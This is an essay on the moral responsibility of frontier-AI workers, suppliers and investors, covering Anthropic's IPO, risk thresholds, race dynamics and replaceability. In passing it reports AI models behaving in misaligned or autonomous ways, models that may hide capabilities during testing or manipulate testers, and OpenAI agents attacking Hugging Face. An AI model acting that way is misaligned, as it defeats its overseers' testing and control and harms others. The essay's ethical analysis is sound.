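# Moral obligations of people who work on, supply and fund frontier AI

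## Who works on frontier AI, and what does it mean to be responsible for it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Some of the people who build these models say publicly that the technology could kill very many people, and they keep building it. In the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

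A lab acts only through people, and many people contribute to each model. Some train it, while others test it for dangers, sell it, pay the invoices, wire the buildings where it runs or fund the work. People disagree about what each contributor owes to those the model might harm. Part of the dispute is over the size of the danger, on which informed people disagree widely. The rest concerns older questions in moral philosophy about harm, risk and shared responsibility, which remain even after someone has settled on an estimate of the danger.

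### From money to release

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its finances. In November 2026 Anthropic and its founders sold investors 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. About $26 billion of the sale was a private placement, in which shares go directly to chosen buyers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* lists the chip maker Nvidia as the buyer of $10 billion of it. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, already owned large stakes. Lenders also provided money through convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the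 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers those notes effectively converted, and he puts the total that Anthropic had raised before the listing at $141 billion, with $131 billion still in hand.

Investors get rather little control for all this money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the directors. The "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares, and employees vote on only a few matters.

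Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, nearly three times the $3.15 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports for personnel. That money goes to machines and the people who supply them. Chip makers design the processors, and data-centre companies build the facilities, supply power and cooling, and maintain the equipment. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* values Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, most of them for computing, at $900.9 billion, and names Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX, AMD and Broadcom among the contractors. A New York Times tally, cited by The Indian Express, comes to at most $807 billion over a decade, and some of those agreements are conditional.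 Anthropic's headcount doesn't include the electricians and technicians who do the physical work, because they work for the suppliers and their subcontractors.

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the company's filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises an Anthropic report that technical staff made up 56% of employees, down from 61% a year earlier. If that share held through September, Anthropic had roughly 3,000 technical staff and 2,300 others. OpenAI is of similar size or larger. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times story, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000, though the plan may have changed.

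The technical staff do two kinds of work. Capabilities researchers and engineers make the models more powerful by assembling data, designing and training the models, and then refining them. Safety staff try to reduce the harm a model may do. They study how to make it behave as intended, test it for dangerous abilities, examine its internals for signs of trouble, and write the policies that govern its release. The 56% does not separate the two groups, and the line between them is blurry. Models now do much of the routine work. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

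Sales, finance, recruiting, legal and operations staff keep the company running but do not work on the models. In the year the Financial Express describes, sales, finance and recruiting grew faster than the technical teams. The company's leadership makes the final decision to release a model. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment to be confident that the systems are safe.

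These groups overlap a good deal. Nvidia makes chips and is also an investor. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report, cites an estimate by Hill.com, which tracks shareholdings in private companies, that some 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million. On that estimate, almost everyone at the company, including recruiters and accountants, also owns a valuable stake in it.

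### Kinds of responsibility

Saying that all these people are responsible for Claude is true but tells us little, because "responsible" covers several different relations. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and sets out what each part can mean. The actor may be a person or an institution. It may also be an AI system, but only as a cause or as something with tasks to perform. On the paper's account, an AI system bears no moral or legal responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The occurrence may be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. The paper adapts four senses of "is responsible for" from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility.

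Suppose a lab releases a model, a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die. It takes little to be causally responsible for those deaths. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For example, if a committee passes a motion by seven votes to two when five would have been enough, no single vote changed the result. But each of the seven voters was a cause, because each vote belongs to some group of five that was enough to pass the motion and would have fallen short without that vote. By the same test, the researcher who trained the model helped cause the deaths, and quite possibly so did the electrician, the recruiter and the investor whose money paid for the chips. In this scheme, someone must be a cause to be morally responsible or legally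 liable, but being a cause is never enough by itself.

Porter and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean being answerable for something that has already happened. The deaths are attributable to the researcher if she was a cause of them, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen them. She is accountable for them, and so a fair target for resentment or a demand for apology, only if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. A researcher who had seen the model break into test networks is much more likely to be responsible in this sense than a recruiter who had no access to the results.

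Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see to something. Porter and colleagues place it under role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. In the hospital case, a security engineer at the lab may have had the job of spotting criminal users before they did damage. A role creates a fair duty only if it is clear, suited to its setting and achievable, and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. If an engineer is ordered to meet a schedule that leaves too little time to make the product acceptably safe, the duty to deliver on time conflicts with the duty to make it safe. Whoever set the schedule is then at least partly at fault.

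The catastrophe that people fear from frontier AI has not happened, so nobody can yet be answerable for it. People can be answerable for decisions and actions that raise its probability, and for smaller harms along the way. Anthropic acknowledges in its first listed risk factor, which Mint quotes, that its models have already behaved "in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. But civil liability, as Porter and colleagues describe it, normally needs a harm that has occurred, so it doesn't easily cover a claim about what a model is capable of doing. Most of what an individual worker or investor has to decide today is therefore forward-looking: whether to start, to carry on, or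 to do the job differently.

The two steps of moral responsibility also explain how a person can act wrongly without being blameworthy. An act is wrong if it breaches a duty, but whether the person deserves blame also depends on what she knew and how free she was. If a safety tester clears a dangerous model because a colleague falsified the results, and she had no reasonable way to know, she has acted wrongly but is not to blame. The colleague is to blame, and he would deserve some blame even if the model turned out to be harmless, because he is responsible for the falsification itself. So someone can argue that work at a frontier lab is wrong without accusing every employee of being a bad person, and an employee's decency and good intentions do not show that the work is permissible.

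Duties also differ in strength. Porter and colleagues describe a moral duty not to harm others actively or without justification, which rests on people's right not to be harmed, and a duty to come to the aid of others "in some circumstances". Most people accept that the first duty is generally stronger. A driver may not run over a pedestrian to get to a well-paid job, but someone who takes that job instead of becoming a paramedic has usually done nothing wrong, even if people die because there are too few paramedics. If training a frontier model is morally like running people over, a high salary and interesting colleagues do not come close to justifying it. Declining to do safety research looks more like not becoming a paramedic, and quite ordinary reasons will excuse a talented person who makes that choice.

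Few jobs in the chain fit either description neatly. The researcher exposes people to a risk of harm, which may or may not count as harming them. The accountant and the electrician contribute to what other people do, which raises the question of complicity, or responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's policy that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He wanted to hold individuals responsible for their own contributions, with allowance for ignorance and compulsion, rather than assign all the responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole.

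Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, extended the problem to software in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her argument that usually no one person at a software company is responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, often on top of code from elsewhere. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware, either of which may be the cause when something breaks. Nissenbaum took blame to require both causation and fault, and many hands make the causation hard to trace.

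Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from the choice of data and task through design, training and selection to monitoring after release, with different people at each stage. A bias in the data can enter early and grow later. Many systems also start from another company's model, which itself had many contributors. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that engineers can address. That seems right but incomplete. Good records would show who did what but not how much each contribution mattered, which may be harder to establish when there are thousands of contributors.

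Blame can also be misplaced. In 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability, despite what Porter and colleagues call well-documented engineering failures at the company. They also warn against people hiding behind the machine's complexity, which Nissenbaum described in 1996 as using the computer as a scapegoat. People at a lab where Claude writes nine-tenths of the code could easily be tempted to do the same. On Porter and colleagues' account, the people who direct the model, review its work and decide to release it are still responsible.

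Much of this difficulty arises for people investigating a disaster after it has happened. A recruiter deciding whether to accept a job at a frontier lab knows what she would be doing there. But she doesn't know how much it would add to the danger, or whether a tiny share in an enormous harm is a grave wrong, a small one or none at all.

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, wrote *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) for people in her position who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The review came out in June 2023 and was substantially updated in August 2024, because the events of the year between had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs (Koehler, 2024). A copy from September 2026 still carries the 2024 text and its verdict, "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours favours some roles that aim directly at reducing risk, and advises readers to avoid most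 others unless they have great trust in the lab's leadership.

That advice puts the recruiter in the same class as the engineer who trains ever larger models, and it offers little guidance to the electrician or the shareholder. Do these groups have duties of different strength, and if so, why?

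## Is building frontier AI wrong in the first place?

Whether the recruiter, the electrician and the shareholder who help a lab have duties of different strength depends first on whether the lab does anything wrong, because nobody can be complicit in something permissible. If the lab is permitted to train and release its models, its accountants need no excuse for paying the bills.

### Risking other people's lives

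The main charge against the labs is that they expose people to a risk of death without their consent. Philosophers call this risk imposition, and it can be wrong even if nothing bad happens. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people they endangered. But sober drivers also endanger people, and a ban on imposing risk without consent would rule out most ordinary activities. So the charge has to depend on how large the risk is, and on whether the people who bear it share in the benefits or had a say.

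In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver to a lab's chief executive deciding whether to release a new model. He thinks the executive has even more reason to hold back, because nobody can calculate the odds of disaster from a new model, about eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver, unlike the executive, asked the people at risk. This argument is a little hasty, because the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than five minutes saved, and much of the dispute is about whether they are large enough to justify the risk.

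Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives, the first atomic test in July 1945. Some Manhattan Project physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Häggström sees a parallel in 2023, when OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the question needed further research, and released it. The parallel is looser than he suggests. The report he quotes is dated 1946, after the test, so the quotation doesn't show what the people in charge had read beforehand. The physicists could also calculate an answer from theory, though an incomplete one. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a much more capable AI model would do,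 which seems to put the labs in a worse position.

Consent is harder to apply to a whole planet than to individuals. In medicine each patient can refuse, but Häggström concedes that if everyone on Earth had a veto, most large engineering projects would stop. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but no lab has either kind of consent.

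### How large is the risk, and how much is too much?

People close to the work give high estimates of the risk. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put it at 10 to 25% in a 2023 interview. Häggström's own estimate in August 2025 was a double-digit percentage. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he also gave a double-digit probability for the destruction of humanity's whole future. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*.

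These numbers don't all refer to the same event or period, and none is based on how often such events have happened in the past. They also come from four people who chose to speak, three of them from one company, so we can't infer much from them about what the typical lab employee believes. Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems improve themselves. In his view, the danger comes mainly from continuing to develop AI towards that point.

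The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Häggström reports that Aaronson set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other threats. The figure covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each new model because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

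Regulators of dangerous industries have had to choose numbers of this sort for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work in Britain, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document that it still publishes as the approach its inspectors use. A risk of death below 1 in 1,000,000 per person per year is "broadly acceptable". When an activity endangers the public for the sake of society at large, a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable however great the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. A risk between these limits is tolerable for the sake of the benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

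The limit is annual, so the comparison depends on how long the AI risk lasts. The table shows how far three estimates exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, first if the whole risk falls within one year, then if it is spread evenly over ten.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | All in one year | Spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times the limit | about equal to the limit |
| 1% | 100 times | about 10 times |
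| 10% | 1,000 times | about 100 times |

Spread over the decade it covers, Hubinger's estimate is therefore an annual risk at least a hundred times the most that HSE would ordinarily let a chemical plant impose on its neighbours. Even that comparison is lenient, because most industries stay far below the limit. Gas, for example, killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain between 1994 and 1999.

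The comparison also leaves out that everyone would die together. HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill 50 people or more, which it considers intolerable if they are likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends that guideline to other death tolls by halving the tolerable frequency each time the number of deaths doubles. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for that, and HSE doubts that the original guideline suits even a burst dam. HSE also stresses that all its figures are guidelines to interpret with common sense. Still, a defender of the labs who accepts an estimate of 1% cannot call the risk ordinary, and has to say what the exceptional reasons are.

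### Is the danger too speculative to count?

A sceptic can reject the estimates instead. No AI system has ever come close to killing everyone, so the figures are hunches, and they come from people who mostly read the same books and talk to one another. Häggström sets out the argument behind them in three steps: machines far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world are possible, they could arrive fairly soon, and unless developers manage to give them suitable goals, they may put other goals ahead of human welfare. He admits that reasonable people can disagree about the timing. Someone who gives each step a one-in-ten chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 0.1% overall. That is about HSE's limit if the risk is spread over a decade, and a somewhat more doubtful person ends up well below it.

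Some people who take the danger seriously have similar doubts about the method. Amodei, in an essay that Häggström quotes at length, complains that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about them turn out wrong. HSE notes that regulators who reason from worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality overestimate risks and cause needless alarm. Multiplying a tiny probability by a large enough disaster could also justify forbidding almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, but even Häggström hesitates to forbid a technology on that calculation alone.

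That last worry has much less force at 1% or 10%, which are not tiny probabilities. Häggström also argues that the burden of proof lies with the developers, and that their safety tests cannot meet it. Testers can try only a small sample of the situations a model will meet. A capable model may notice that it is being tested and hide what it can do. And a lab has to run the model before it can test it, which is risky if the model is good at manipulating the testers. These arguments don't establish a probability, and a sceptic can still say that the danger is small for other reasons. But to stay under the limit, a person has to be about 99.9% sure that AI will not kill everyone in the next ten years, and a senior safety researcher at a leading lab says he is less than 90% sure. He may be wrong, and insiders can exaggerate the importance of their own work, but it would be odd to give his opinion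 no weight.

### What delay costs

In the best-developed case for going ahead, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that the risk may be large. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who will soon die without a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from causes that a superintelligence might teach us to cure, so refusing to build it also has a death toll.

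In his simplest model, only the life expectancy of people now alive matters. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

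But humanity can also launch later, once the technology is safer, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. So, very roughly, a year's delay saves more existing lives than it loses if the safety work done in that year lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's models also account for time discounting, quality of life and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. In these models the best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many versions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full release, because researchers learn fastest when they have the actual system to study.

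Bostrom gives everyone the same constant chance of dying each year, a simplification that biases his models towards haste. With an average of 40 years left to live, that chance is 2.5%, about three times the real death rate. Most people's deaths are decades away, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the models assume.

Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach, which counts only people alive today, and only their own expected well-being. Many people care at least as much about their grandchildren, or about humanity carrying on at all, and Häggström expects that almost anyone offered a thousand-year life at a 20% risk of extinction by 2030 would think the offer mad. If the earth could support 10 quadrillion future people, as Bostrom once estimated, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. *Why I reject the longtermist argument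 against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that in other fields almost nobody accepts large losses now for the sake of such forecasts. Häggström prefers to leave distant generations out of the argument, since he thinks the lives of people now alive are reason enough to avoid the risk.

The surgery comparison also obscures who decides, because the heart patient chooses for herself, while a lab would be operating on everyone at once, including healthy children who could safely wait for a better surgeon. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick gain from an early launch while the young do better to wait, and he argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed. He does not discuss whether anyone has to agree, and he does not claim to have shown what governments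 should do. In a discussion thread on the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the paper's narrow standpoint.

The paper also makes a more practical argument that a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous firms or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. A state strong enough to enforce a ban might become oppressive, or a temporary halt might become permanent and deprive humanity of AI's benefits. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that racing is safer.

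### Does permission from governments settle it?

Frontier AI is a lawful business, and governments could stop it. One view is that elected legislators should weigh the technology's risks against its benefits, and that a private firm does no wrong by working within the rules they set. HSE's limit for multiple deaths came from such a process, based on studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Parliament discussed the plants' risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. The people living nearby did not each consent, but officials had measured the risk and accountable politicians had accepted it on their behalf. American politicians can do the same with AI. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a regulator. If Congress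 rejects the bill, perhaps society has accepted the risk.

This argument deserves more weight than critics of the labs usually give it, because private individuals who overrule their government whenever they disagree about risk can do harm too. But it is strongest where officials have examined the danger and made a decision, and in the United States they have hardly begun. Common Dreams reports that the industry has spent heavily on lobbying and election campaigns to keep stronger rules away. A company that helped to prevent a ban can hardly treat the lack of one as public consent. Most of the people at risk also live in other countries and can't vote in American elections.

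### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

Labs often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing. Whether an employee can defend her own job this way is a separate question. Carlsmith takes the companies' argument seriously. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that medical and economic benefits do not justify the present risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that others may do so anyway.

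The defence works only if the rival is less careful and the careful lab reduces the total danger by taking part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless lab working alone carries a 12% chance of catastrophe, and that a careful competitor would lower this to 10% by setting a better example and sharing its safety research. If the competition also makes everyone hurry, and that adds four points, the careful lab has raised the risk to 14%. The industry's history gives some reason for concern. Häggström describes how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, how distrust of DeepMind helped to produce OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI. The result was four competing labs, whose founders could each claim to be the responsible one.

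A deeper objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If every lab reasons "they will race, so we must", they all race, though all would prefer that nobody did. Häggström regards taking part for this reason as anti-social behaviour, even if the reasoning explains well what the labs do. Some decision theorists add that people who reason alike should choose as if for all of them. On that view each lab should refuse to race, because it wants them all to refuse.

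Carlsmith replies that the policy works only on people whose choices are correlated with yours. Some of those in the race, and some who might enter it, say openly that they would press ahead whatever anyone else did, so a careful lab that drops out just leaves them in front. He allows that some decision theories might tell the lab to act as those rivals would if they had better values, but finds that less natural. His reply seems right about such rivals, and it defeats the claim that every lab must refuse regardless of what the others do. It applies less to a lab whose main rivals would slow down if it did. What people say in the middle of a race is also weak evidence of what they would do after a rival stopped, or under a treaty. Carlsmith doesn't treat the reply as permission to go ahead, either. He wants a coordinated and enforceable halt until the science is much better, thinks a wiser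 world would not allow any company to build superintelligence, and can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should drop out on its own.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, in effect accuses the labs of giving up on coordination too early. In his account, reported by Common Dreams, people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon thinks such a gamble would need extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and he doesn't believe they have that confidence. He considers agreements among American labs on the pace of development more feasible since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, and says that doing so may take costly measures such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

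Despite their different choices of employer, Coxon and Carlsmith both want a coordinated slowdown, and neither thinks the labs are ready. They disagree about what a lab may do before a slowdown is agreed. Coxon's demand for extraordinary confidence may be too strict, since a lab that waits for certainty about its rivals could lose whatever influence it has. But he is right that a lab can't use the race as a defence if coordination becomes possible, and a lab that relies on this defence has a duty to keep trying to coordinate. A company that resisted every proposed agreement could not then defend itself by pointing to the lack of one.

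### Where each view leads

Someone who puts the risk at 1% or more and rejects the race defence should conclude that frontier labs are committing a very serious wrong. Useful products don't come close to justifying it, and everyone who contributes should consider whether they are complicit.

Under the race defence, whether building frontier AI is permissible depends on the lab. A company may build it if the company is more careful than those it would otherwise leave in front, lowers the overall danger by competing, and keeps working for a halt. A reckless competitor acts wrongly even if it does much the same research. The careful company's work can also become wrong later, for instance if it cuts its safety tests to keep up.

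A reader who shares Bostrom's assumptions and doesn't think consent is required will see building superintelligence as permissible and perhaps admirable. She should still object if a lab ignores bad test results or skips a short pause that would have made the system much safer. If she thinks consent is required, a favourable balance of life-years isn't enough, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who has refused, even if the operation would probably save him. A sceptic who is confident that the chance of extinction is far below 0.1% has no objection based on that risk.

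Among people who fear only ordinary harms, those who worry about jobs will find little basis in conventional business ethics for condemning a lab. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, observe that people usually consider automation a permissible way of harming workers, largely because it benefits almost everyone in the long run, and that on the standard view a firm may replace staff with machines if it gives proper notice. They also expect that very rapid automation would cause serious unemployment and perhaps unrest. The standard view developed when firms were replacing some of their workers while other firms were hiring. If AI displaced most kinds of worker at once and the gains went to a few owners, the usual justification would be much weaker, though the remedy might well be taxes and support for the unemployed rather than an end to the research.

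Misuse of a lab's model, such as for fraud or hacking, fits HSE's middle band as long as the harm stays on the same scale as in other tolerated industries. In that band, HSE expects a company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under that standard, a lab may build a model that some criminals will abuse, but it acts wrongly if it releases the model without the required safeguards.

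## If someone else would do the job anyway, does it matter who does it?

An engineer might accept that her lab does wrong by building ever more capable models, but defend her own job on the grounds that the lab would replace her and the models would come out at about the same time. Her resignation may change little more than who does the work. This defence differs from the companies' claim that a less careful rival would overtake them, because a lab that drops out may change who leads the industry.

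### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case of this kind comes from Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research harder.

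Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. By that standard George should take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks a utilitarian can't easily avoid this answer by pointing to further consequences. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an excerpt published by the University of Notre Dame, he considers the guilt George might feel afterwards. If taking the job was right, the guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and it would be odd to give it much weight. George also isn't prominent enough for other people to follow his example.

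Williams objects that this reasoning treats George making weapons and a stranger making them as interchangeable unless the results differ. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and he connects this with integrity, the unity between a person's actions and the commitments he has built his life around. If George took the job, he would spend his working days on something he deeply opposes, only because of what another man would otherwise do.

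That is a real loss to George, but if he refuses the job and the keener chemist invents a worse gas, other people might die because he kept his integrity. Williams doesn't treat integrity as decisive in every case. In a companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to release nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots the other one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. The integrity objection also applies only to people who oppose their own work. It applies to an engineer who thinks her lab is risking everyone's lives and stays because it would only hire someone else, but not to one who expects frontier AI to do great good.

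Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that someone else will do it if he doesn't. In the example he is right by stipulation, but real employees have to find out whether someone else would do their work, which is harder than it looks.

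### Would the lab hire someone just as good?

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if you did not. William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) uses it to compare careers. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, someone slightly less effective might take the post and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then save only one extra life a week. She might do far more good in a lucrative job if she gave away most of her pay, because whoever would otherwise have that job would probably keep the money.

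MacAskill extends this to industries that do harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, the company will probably emit about as much carbon dioxide as it would have if someone else had taken the job. Her taking it leaves nobody worse off and benefits the people who receive her donations. He cites as a precedent Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

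This version of the argument works only if Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would. Schindler met that condition by deliberately running his factories badly, but an engineer at a lab could hardly do the same for long. In MacAskill's charity example, the runner-up saves nine lives for every ten that Sophie saves. The runner-up for a job in capabilities research would presumably make nine steps of progress for every ten of hers, so if that progress is dangerous, the best candidate does the most harm. MacAskill does allow Sophie to do more harm than her replacement if she doesn't intend it and her donations do much more good, but then her donations, not her replaceability, justify taking the job.

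80,000 Hours makes the same point about the runner-up in its review of jobs at frontier labs, and concludes that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong". Its other main reason is that talent is scarce, which it infers from the labs' high salaries and fast hiring. If a lab has fifty vacancies and finds only forty people it considers good enough, one more good applicant displaces nobody and adds to the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours wrote this in 2024, before AI models did most of the coding. Anthropic has grown rapidly since then, which suggests that it still wants more people than it has. But growth alone doesn't show how many nearly equal applicants a lab turns away, and the shortage is surely worse for people who can design a training run than for people who can process invoices.

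Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in his thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) that comparing a worker with her immediate replacement is too simple, because each hire sets off a chain of further replacements. Suppose Alice takes a job at one lab that would otherwise have gone to Bob. Bob then takes a job at a second lab that would have gone to Carol, and Carol goes to work for a bank. On the simple comparison, Alice's effect is only the gap in skill between her and Bob. But Bob is still building frontier AI for a different employer, so the industry has gained Alice and lost Carol. If the second lab had hired Carol as well, the industry would have lost nobody. On the other hand, if Bob had gone into safety research after his rejection, Alice's arrival would have done some good.

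80,000 Hours promoted the replaceability argument in its early years, but retreated from it in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). The article advised readers to ask a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, and said that anyone who used replaceability to claim a small impact would need a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors. The review of lab jobs goes further and says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That seems too dismissive. If a lab has two hundred nearly identical applicants for a post, it would be a mistake to credit whoever gets it with all the work she does there. But it is also a mistake, and a more convenient one, for an applicant to simply assume that she makes no difference.

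### Contributions too small to notice

An engineer whom nobody could replace may still say that her part is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). A hundred bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they come back with moral qualms. Each lunch is a hundred beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

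Glover's solution, the principle of divisibility, is that if it takes a hundred acts like mine to do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm. He meant this for harms that come in degrees, such as hunger. In an election, a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that doesn't change the result is not obviously a fraction of a victory.

Derek Parfit took up the problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought it a mistake to ignore tiny chances and tiny effects when very many people are at stake, and also to credit each person with an equal share of a joint result. Suppose five people rescue 25 others, but four rescuers would have been enough. If the fifth could have saved a different person elsewhere, he should have done that, because the other four would have saved all 25 without him. Equal shares would credit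 him with five of the lives saved, and so seem to justify his joining the rescue.

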